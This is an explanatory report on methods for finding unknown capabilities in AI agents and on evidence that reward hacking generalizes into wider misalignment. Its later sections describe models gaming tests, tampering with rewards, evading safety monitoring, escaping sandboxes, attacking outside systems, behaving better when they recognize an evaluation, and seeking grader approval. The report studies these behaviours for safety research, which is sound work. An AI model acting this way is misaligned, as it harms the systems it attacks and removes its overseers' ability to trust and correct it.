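1. Create some random controllers (programs that drive the robot), run each one, and record where the robot ends up and how much charge it has left.
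2. Put each controller in the cell for its final position. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the most charge left.
3. Pick a stored controller at random, change it slightly and run the new version.
4. Store the new version if its cell is empty or if it beats the controller already there. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out.

MAP-Elites returns up to 100 controllers that end in different places, whereas an ordinary optimizer would return only the one that saves the most battery, which might be one that never moves. The search can also use a controller from one cell to find controllers for others, because a small change to it may produce a behaviour that belongs in a distant cell.

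Researchers usually summarize an archive with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a behaviour, so if the search fills 37 of the 100 cells, coverage is 37%. The quality-diversity score is the total performance of all the stored behaviours. If the 37 controllers leave 60% of the charge on average, the score is 37 × 0.6 = 22.2. The two numbers respond differently to new discoveries:

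| Change to the archive | Coverage | Quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 22.2 |
| A controller with a performance of 0.3 fills an empty cell | 38% | 22.5 |
| A controller with a performance of 0.9 replaces one with 0.5 | 37% | 22.6 |

Coverage of 37% means that 37% of the cells are filled, but the archive may hold a different share of what the robot can do. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no behaviour belongs in it or because the search failed to find one that does. If walls and shelves take up 50 of the cells, the robot has reached 74% of the places it could reach. Coverage also depends on cell size. On a 5 by 5 grid of the same warehouse, the 37 small cells would fall into 10 to 25 of the larger ones, so coverage could be between 40% and 100%.

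Leaving out a feature can hide a whole class of behaviour. The robot may be able to reach the same spot by driving around a shelf or by pushing the shelf over. Both controllers belong in the same cell, and if pushing uses more battery, the archive discards that controller. Neither the coverage nor the score would reveal the loss. The tester can fix this by adding a yes-or-no feature for whether anything fell over, which doubles the grid to 200 cells. If the robot can reach all 37 places without knocking anything over, and 12 of them by knocking something over, the archive now has 49 entries. Coverage falls to 24.5%, although the list of behaviours is more complete.

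The tester can't add every feature that might matter, because each one multiplies the number of cells. Six features with 10 ranges each make a million cells. Researchers can instead divide the space into a fixed number of irregular regions, an option Mouret (2018) mentions in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. This limits the size of the archive but makes each region coarser. Mouret also acknowledges that MAP-Elites needs many trials to produce a varied set of good behaviours.

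### A walking robot's 13,000 gaits

The classic use of such an archive is to help a damaged robot walk again. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues used a six-legged robot with 18 motors and a controller with 36 adjustable numbers. They described each gait by the share of time that each leg touched the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After simulating millions of behaviours, the program had found about 13,000 different gaits, filling about 83% of the cells.

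The researchers then damaged the real robot, for instance by removing a leg. The robot tried a promising gait from the archive and measured its speed. It then updated the predicted speeds of similar gaits using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates untested values from similar tested ones. It repeated this until a gait reached at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait in the archive. Across the four kinds of damage, this typically took about a minute and eight trials. With one leg missing, the robot's median speed was 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait.

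Nobody had told the program which injuries to prepare for, so the archive was varied enough to contain useful gaits that its designers had not planned. The results were similar when the researchers described gaits by the tilt of the body or by six features chosen at random from 63. This is encouraging, but recovery requires only one good gait for each injury, whereas an archive used to find hazards would need to contain every dangerous behaviour. The study did not attempt this much harder test.

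The archive also describes what the robot's body can do under many different controllers, not what one trained policy can do. To chart a trained policy, a tester has to leave its network unchanged and vary only its inputs, such as the starting position, the instruction or the skill label. The tester should also rerun each stored behaviour, because the simplest form of MAP-Elites runs each candidate only once. If a policy reaches a cell by luck in one run out of 1,000, a search with 10,000 runs will almost certainly fill that cell, even though the policy can't reach it reliably.

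A network can learn the features instead of a person choosing them. METRA, the skill-discovery method that measures distance in time steps, learns coordinates that could serve as the axes of a grid. But it can place two states close together even when the change between them is hard to undo, so an intact vase and a broken one could easily share a cell.

### Working out what each capability requires and causes

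An archive shows that an agent did something, but not under what conditions the agent could repeat it. A group at Arizona State University has developed methods that produce a readable description of each capability, including the conditions it needs and its likely results. The methods treat the agent as a black box, using only its behaviour.

Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, present a method called QACE. It needs the names of the agent's capabilities and a vocabulary of facts that are either true or false, such as "the arm is empty". In their example, a café robot can pick up an item, put it down or move. The finished description of picking up an item looks like this:

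| Part of the description | Content |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The arm is empty, the battery has charge, and the robot and the item are in the same place |
| Result with 70% probability | The robot holds the item |
| Result with 20% probability | The battery loses its charge |
| Result with 10% probability | Nothing changes |

QACE starts with an empty description and adds one fact at a time. A fact can be a condition of a capability or one of its effects, and in each case there are three possibilities. For example, the battery may have to be charged before the robot can pick something up, may have to be empty, or may not matter. The café robot has three capabilities and five kinds of fact, so even a simple count gives 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 places to fill, and 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible descriptions. QACE avoids checking them all by settling each place separately. This takes at most three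 pairwise comparisons per place, or 90 in total, though one comparison may need several attempts.

For each comparison, a planning program looks for instructions that would have different results under the two possibilities. To find out whether the robot needs a charged battery to pick up a can, it might have the robot run its battery down and then try. If the robot succeeds, QACE rules out the version in which charge is necessary. If the robot can't carry out the instructions, QACE tries again from a different starting state. Once QACE has settled the conditions and possible effects, it estimates the probability of each effect by counting how often it occurred.

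Verma and colleagues prove that the description includes every possible result and no impossible ones, as long as the vocabulary contains every fact that matters. They also prove that the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of repetitions grows, provided that the observations are enough to distinguish the effects. Both proofs also rely on QACE observing the complete state of the environment and on nothing else changing it.

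They tested the method on five simulated agents, including the café robot, a driving agent and an elevator controller. Four of these also worked with GLIB, an earlier method. On those four, QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as one version of GLIB to reach the accuracy at which that version stopped improving. QACE was also faster on three of the four. GLIB did slightly better on a warehouse robot, which had only two capabilities and so little to learn about. QACE's descriptions stayed accurate in tests with more objects than it had seen while learning.

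These tests ran each set of instructions five times. A side effect that occurs in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of the five. QACE pools results from many queries, so it would probably find that side effect eventually, but it would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs.

### Finding the capabilities as well

QACE can't find a capability that isn't on the list it receives, but an earlier method from the same group doesn't need a list. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, gave agents random tasks in four simple video games and recorded every change that the vocabulary could express. Each kind of change became a possible capability. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, for example, a monster next to the player was alive before and dead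 afterwards, so the program recorded defeating the monster as a possible capability. The program then worked out the conditions for each capability by testing whether the agent could get from one state to another. Volunteers predicted the agents' behaviour faster and more accurately with these descriptions than with a list of keystrokes. However, every action in these games had a predictable result, and the proof that the method finds every capability requires unlimited recordings.

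*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest version, PCML, which also handles uncertain results. PCML keeps two descriptions of each capability. Suppose a household robot has cleaned a room several times, always with a vacuum cleaner and a charged battery. The pessimistic description includes only the exact situations in which the robot has been observed to succeed. The optimistic one also includes every situation that the evidence doesn't yet rule out, such as having an empty battery. PCML then looks for instructions that lead to a situation where the two descriptions differ, and uses the results to bring them closer together.

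This approach revealed odd limits and side effects in language-model agents. An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini moved around a 7 by 7 grid with locked doors and lava. When told to go to the north-west part of the grid, it succeeded only about 10% of the time, and it sometimes picked up a key and opened a door that it didn't need. It fetched a blue key from the south-west part 80% of the time when it started in the north-west, but it failed when it started near the key. A simulated robot arm controlled by Llama 3.1 put a green block on a yellow one in only about 6% of attempts, and in 40% of attempts it picked up the whole tower of blocks.

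Bramblett and colleagues measured the average difference between the predicted probability of each result and how often it actually occurred. PCML reduced this error by about 60% for the grid agent and 20% for the robot arm, whose behaviour was much more erratic, compared with giving random instructions. The better of two versions also reduced it by 60% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the cooking game *Overcooked*. These figures come from five runs per agent and leave out situations in which the agent never achieved what it was told to do, so they don't show how well PCML predicts the side effects of such attempts.

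PCML's final output is the pessimistic description, which the researchers consider safer. It suits someone who wants to rely on the robot, because it covers only what the robot has already done. Someone looking for dangerous capabilities should prefer the optimistic description, since the pessimistic one leaves out everything the robot might do in new situations. But neither description includes effects that PCML has never observed. In the tests, the program could stop early after 20 queries in a row had added nothing new. If each query had a 1% chance of triggering some side effect, 20 queries would miss it 82% of the time.

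The language-model agents in these tests ran in small simulated worlds that met all of PCML's assumptions. The environment of an agent with a shell and an internet connection would not meet them all. PCML requires observing the whole environment, but nobody can record the full state of every machine such an agent can reach. It also requires returning the environment to earlier states, which testers can do with a sandbox but not with a live website or an email already sent.

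The fixed vocabulary is probably the most serious limitation. If its only facts were "the tests pass" and "the file has changed", the description of an agent like ROME would show that it can repair software, but could not show that it had opened a connection to an outside machine. Adding facts helps, but 30 yes-or-no facts already allow more than a billion combinations.

### Letting a language model invent the tests

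A language model can propose tests in ordinary language, so nobody needs to supply features or a vocabulary. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) has one model, the "scientist", design tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can fill both roles.

The process starts with an archive of a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist reads some tasks from the archive and writes a program that defines two versions of a new task, with instructions and a scoring method. GPT-4o judges the answers if a simple program can't score them. The scientist sees how the subject did and can revise the task up to five times, for instance to make an easy one harder. Software then finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new task is interestingly different. If it is, the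 archive stores the task and whether the subject succeeded.

The main experiment used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as both scientist and subject. In 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty check, and software sorted them into 25 clusters such as puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. The run cost about $450, or 34 cents per passing task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online. But it failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row, and when asked to reverse a sentence and replace "dog" with "cat", it left the word "dog" unchanged.

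Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results. They judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. Agreement between the automated scores and human judgements reached an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision, the share of reported successes that are real, with recall, the share of real successes that the scoring reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a judge with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.90 would have an F1 score of 0.86, and 18% of the successes it reported would be false. The actual judge accepted wrong answers slightly more often than it rejected right ones. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, because a dangerous new ability is likely to involve tasks that are hard to judge.

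The threshold for success was also low. The subject had to succeed in at least three of five attempts, and a model with a true success rate of 30% would pass this test about 16% of the time. The archive is therefore best treated as a list of leads, and anything important on it needs to be tested with many more attempts.

### How complete is such a list?

After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of new proposals were still passing the novelty check. At that rate, another 1,000 rounds would have added about 200 tasks, so the list was incomplete. But the rate doesn't show how much was missing, because GPT-4o also judged which tasks were new, and a lenient judge could keep accepting variations of old tasks indefinitely.

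Changing the scientist had a large effect. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, including musical composition and languages for imaginary species. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same scientist but different random numbers, the final collections were similar. This consistency shows that a model tends to generate the same kinds of test each time, not that the list is complete.

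Testers could estimate how many capabilities remain undiscovered by borrowing the method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one scientist model finds 200 capabilities, another finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. The second model found 60 of the first model's 200, or 30%. If the two searches were independent, it would also have found about 30% of all capabilities, so the total would be 150 / 0.3 = 500. The combined list has 290 entries, which would leave about 210 undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because language models learn from much of the same text and are likely to overlook the same things.

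Lu and colleagues recommend using their method alongside existing tests. They tested it only on single answers to written questions. An agent that uses tools might reveal an ability only after 40 steps in a working environment, which the scientist would have to build along with the task.

Later work tries to choose tests more efficiently. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model breaks a field such as mathematics into many narrow capabilities. Software then places similar capabilities close together in a space with few dimensions, without hand-chosen features. A Gaussian process, which Cully and colleagues used for gaits, predicts how the model being tested will score on each untested capability and how uncertain each prediction is. The system can use this uncertainty to choose the next test.

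This saves tests if similar capabilities have similar scores, as the method assumes. If a model scores 90% on five kinds of algebra problem, there is little reason to test a sixth kind that lies between them. But reinforcement learning on a narrow task could produce a skill that the model's scores on similar tasks don't predict, and the method might never test for it. The tests also come from a list written by a language model, so *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* does more to improve the order of testing than to widen the range of tests.

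### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost in the published tests | Guarantee | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites archive | Millions of simulated behaviours for one robot | None that it will fill every cell it could | Behaviours that differ only in features nobody chose |
| Capability descriptions (QACE and PCML) | Hours, or up to two days, per run in small simulated worlds | Correct in the long run if the assumptions hold | Effects that the vocabulary can't express, and very rare ones |
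| Tests invented by a language model | About $450 for 5,000 proposals | None | Tasks that the scientist doesn't think of or can't judge |

The method with the strongest guarantee also needs the most restricted environment. For a robot with a good simulator, a tester can sensibly start with an archive and then use queries to find when the most worrying behaviours occur. For a language model with tools, invented tests are the most practical starting point, preferably with several different scientist models. The test results can also improve the other methods. If an invented task shows that an agent can change a firewall rule, the tester can add "a firewall rule has changed" to the vocabulary or the archive's features and look for other ways the agent does it.

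Testers can also plant a few known capabilities in a copy of the agent and see how many the search finds. For example, they could train the copy to do something unusual when it sees a certain file, then give it to colleagues who don't know about it. If the colleagues miss three of five such abilities, then finding no hazards in the original agent is weak evidence that it has none.

### The European rule on open-ended testing

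European rules now encourage developers to look for abilities that nobody has named. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a safety chapter for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Measure 3.2, companies that sign the Code agree to include "open-ended testing of the model" in their evaluations to better understand the systemic risk, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

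Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later.

Measure 3.2 doesn't specify how long open-ended testing should last, which method to use or how to decide when testers have found enough. Its example methods include benchmarks, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A company could probably meet the requirement with any of the methods in the table above, or by having a group of experts try things out for a few days. METR (2025), the outside evaluator, includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours in a safety framework based on the Code.

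The Code also requires companies to report their evaluation results to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples have only about a 5% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts. The AI Office can ask for more random samples, and the Code also requires companies to include any trajectories that matter for understanding a risk, though companies can only include those their own searches have found.

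## Judging how far a harmful discovery spreads

When a search turns up a harmful discovery, the team has to work out how much of the agent's behaviour it affects. A coding agent that learned to edit test files in one environment might do so only there, or it might cheat on any task that has a grader, or even take harmful actions on tasks that nobody grades. A patch to the environment may be enough in the first case, but in the last the team may have to throw away part of the training run.

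### Sudden switches

Good behaviour in an environment can end abruptly as agents improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported in 2022 that more capable agents sometimes switched suddenly to exploiting a faulty reward. To see how this can happen, suppose an honest route always earns 3, while an exploit earns 10 but needs 20 correct steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the exploit in about 12% of attempts, earning 1.2 on average. At 95%, it completes the exploit in about 36% of attempts and earns 3.6 on average, which is more than the honest route.

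The exploit becomes better than the honest route at about 94%, so a small gain in skill can make an agent switch to it almost completely. A team that approved an environment using a small model should check it again before training a stronger one.

In this example the damage stays in one environment. A language model uses the same network for every task, so learning to cheat on one task could change what it does on others.

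### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an effect in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. "Emergent misalignment" means harmful behaviour on tasks unrelated to the training. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the study's design and repeat it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

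The Anthropic researchers taught a model several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, which are generated articles and papers that the model trains on like ordinary text. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where the tricks worked. Models that discovered the tricks later misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Training on the documents alone had not raised the misalignment score, which suggests that the reinforcement learning was responsible.

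Outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments, so they couldn't tell whether the result was general. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. They chose programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, and left three ways to pass the tests without solving them. When the prompt described these tricks but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When the models knew about the tricks only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

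The Olmo models then took six misalignment tests. One of these, Frame Colleague, accounts for much of the result:

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

As a control, the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled. Olmo 32B became significantly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker because its control also became slightly more misaligned. Unlike in Anthropic's study, the documents alone raised the score of two models. In a setup that mistakenly combined documents and prompts, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned after training.

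A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways, but how much varies a lot between models and tests. A team that checks for this should look at each test separately, because a model that scores 65% for misconduct on one test and almost zero on the rest can have a fairly reassuring average.

The team may not be able to rely on the model's written reasoning either. Developers often add a penalty to keep a model's outputs close to those of the original model. With a larger penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to cheat, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem, and it misbehaved less elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized the trick more than it had reasoned about it.

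### Training on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic tried a version closer to real training in August 2026. It trained a large Opus-class model on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments. In each, either a model had cheated during a real training run or a quality review had found that cheating was possible.

The resulting model pursued high scores and accepted potential harm to get them. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. In security exercises where another language model made up the result of every tool call, it broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other simulated systems.

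Anthropic ran the same security simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. In September, Anthropic gave figures for one scenario, which drew on the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. The task had no honest solution, and the exploits were deliberately simple so that the test measured willingness more than skill. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs (error bar about 26% to 52%), while eight production models never carried it out.

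An error bar that wide suggests about 50 runs. If each production model also had about 50 runs, it could have a true attack rate of up to 6% and still show no attacks.

Comparing one model before and after training gives good evidence that the training changed it, since most other things stay the same, but doesn't show that the cheating was responsible. More training of any kind might make a model more single-minded, and neither comparison group that Anthropic names had equal training on repaired versions of the 80 environments. The drift in Olmo 7B's control is weak evidence that extra training has an effect of its own. The exposure to cheating was also extreme, because all 80 environments were exploitable. In its production mix that spring, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of environments, some of them for other faults.

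### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

Cheating might spread because the model learns one general rule, to do whatever the grader rewards, instead of a separate trick for each environment. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model acts just like one that follows the developer's intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by changing what the model has learned about its grader.

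They take two copies of a model and train them on opposite sets of synthetic documents. One set claims that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer loops. The other set claims the reverse. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If R₁ is the share of the first copy's programs that use the compact form, and R₂ the share of the second's, the score is

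Δ = ln( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A positive score means the model's behavior agrees with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a model already uses one form nearly all the time and that form's rate can barely rise.

The documents have to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things. An earlier version described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it. Højmark and colleagues tested the final method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

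They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The preference changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

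| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the notable change is the drop to 9%. How often it broke the promise depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Good behavior in a test may only mean that a model like this has correctly inferred what the test rewards.

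Measured this way, the tendency was also stronger in versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. Their average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Højmark and colleagues hadn't trained these models themselves, which makes the result more convincing.

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't show how released models behave. Models also failed to recall the planted facts on some tasks, and a few transcripts show a model choosing what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that. OpenAI had similar trouble late in capabilities training, when models' reasoning about tests had become so elaborate that researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

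### Why varied training may favour the general rule

Developers train models on many kinds of task to make them broadly capable, but this may also favour grader-seeking, the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as grader-seeking, and each update that rewards either behaviour makes it 10% more common. After 100 updates in that environment alone, both have grown equally, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common.

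If the same 100 updates cover 100 environments, each with its own trick, then every trick gets one update, but the general habit gets all 100. The habit becomes about 13,800 times as common as before and ends up more than 12 times as common as any one trick.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* also includes this competition. On a log-log graph of initial rarity against variety, a roughly straight line separates the runs in which reward-seeking comes to dominate from those in which it doesn't. Van der Weij and colleagues similarly predict in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) that more varied training with the same computing budget favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

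If this is right, repairing faulty environments won't be enough. The forum post *anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that models would probably learn to think about their graders even where cheating is impossible, because doing so is a quick way to earn the intended reward. Højmark and colleagues also point out that training can't penalize a reward-seeking model that correctly anticipates what its grader will reward. Repairs would still prevent such a model from learning that harmful shortcuts earn reward.

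### What the Claude incidents say about causes

The four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems are a test of these ideas on models nobody had trained to misbehave. They involved four models and seven runs, all in security exercises built by one partner. The prompts wrongly said there was no internet access and didn't specify which systems were in scope.

Anthropic identified two recurring failures. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, or taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

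The evidence of bias is clearest for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning for only about 1% of the results.

The researchers also restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. At one decision point, they added signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, the same as before. When they added a message stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

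The model seems to have kept going partly because of momentum. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

The other cases were different enough that one habit learned from cheating seems unlikely to explain them all. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In reruns, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up eight times, but a software error kept the exercise running.

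Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning. In Mythos 5, mild forms fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, whereas biased reasoning should have become more common if training had rewarded it directly. In certain computer tasks, the share of episodes in which the model excused risky or dishonest acts by saying the setting was simulated also fell, from 0.65% to 0.14%. Claude Opus 5 finished training with a higher rate of such excuses, 0.21%, yet it behaved much better than Mythos 5 in later simulations of the incidents. The rate of these excuses in training therefore poorly predicts how a model behaves elsewhere.

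None of this rules out the training as a cause. Training may have strengthened persistence in general, and the mild cases may have little to do with the severe ones. Anthropic reports that it found no single root cause, though it suspects that cheating in flawed environments is the main reason some models try to leave their sandboxes more than others.

There is better evidence that something was missing from the training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included a few environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Training for the second left them out and also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing those environments a mistake.

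In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic started from a checkpoint halfway through reinforcement learning and added a larger set of such environments. It scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, in 60 simulated runs per model. The average was about 5.2 at the starting checkpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with the added environments.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) suggest that conflict between the values a model learns and the behaviour that later training rewards is another contributing factor. They taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests in a particular disguise. By the end, 92% of its harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model, which was given the same rewards but never taught the rules. This resembles how Mythos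 5 explained away its evidence, but it comes from a much smaller model and doesn't show what happened in Claude's training.

### Independent findings

Most of this evidence comes from the company that trained the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings.

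It did publish a narrower review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were apparently trying to understand how the exercise's scoring program worked. This behavior fits grader-seeking better than the Claude incidents do, in which the models were trying to get the exercise's answer. But 7% of the transcripts METR examined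 were spoofed, which makes conclusions about motive less certain.

A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The evaluator and setup differed from those in the other incident, so the problem was not confined to one partner's faulty exercise.

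### Do deliberately trained models exaggerate the danger?

There are good reasons to discount the 80-environment experiment, and its 38% attack rate is almost no evidence of how often a released model would carry out the simulated Hugging Face attack. The experiment trained models on exploitable environments and gave them a test with no honest solution, and production models never carried out the attack. The open replication found uneven effects, and EleutherAI had trouble getting some models to generalize cheating at all.

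On the other hand, Anthropic's ordinary tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as what happened. The company had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. When it built one afterwards, the results were striking:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other coding tasks |
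|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A behavior that occurs in 82% of runs would show up in the first few attempts, so the earlier tests must have lacked the right conditions, and repeating them would probably not have helped. The last column also shows that boundary-breaking wasn't limited to security work or to Mythos 5.

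These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. In every security run with severe harm, the model had also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

Newer models scored better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have behaved better because they recognized the test. If they recognized it, the improvement might not carry over to real work.

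A model deliberately trained to cheat is most useful for learning what kinds of misconduct cheating can lead to and whether monitors would catch them. To estimate how likely a production model is to do these things, a team has to test that model under conditions similar to deployment.

### Rolling back, repairing and retraining

When a team finds a harmful habit during training, it can compare the current checkpoint with the last one before the habit appeared. The comparison should include tests that resemble the original task, tests with a different kind of grader, and tests with no grader. If misconduct has risen only on the original task, repairing that task and training further may be enough. Small increases are easy to miss, and a team needs about 280 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%.

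Going back to an earlier checkpoint loses little training if someone notices the problem early. Anthropic lost only three days of training when it rolled back Claude Mythos Preview, but it didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training. The team also has to change the environments, or the model will probably learn the same habits again.

Anthropic made broader repairs during a month-long freeze on environment changes, which began in April. It rebuilt the software behind its environments, required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, and asked each environment's builders to test it. It reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them.

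Even a few wrongly dismissed warnings can weaken such a repair. Suppose 100 environments are faulty, monitors flag 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 9 of those flags. Then 19 faulty environments stay in training, 10 that the monitors missed and 9 that the reviewers dismissed. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Developers can also try to limit how far cheating spreads. One approach is inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that using it doesn't amount to defying them. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which documents that presented cheating as acceptable didn't prevent wider misalignment once a model had learned to cheat.

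Training on good behaviour may work better, as it did in Anthropic's follow-up on Mythos 5. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits also improved behaviour in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

Training a model to follow a set of rules doesn't make faulty rewards safe. Khursheed and colleagues trained the original gpt-oss-20b, and versions of it that had already learned a set of rules, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original's cheating rate on one test rose from 3% to 38%. The rule-trained versions also learned to cheat, even though one of their rules forbade gaming an evaluation, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original's.
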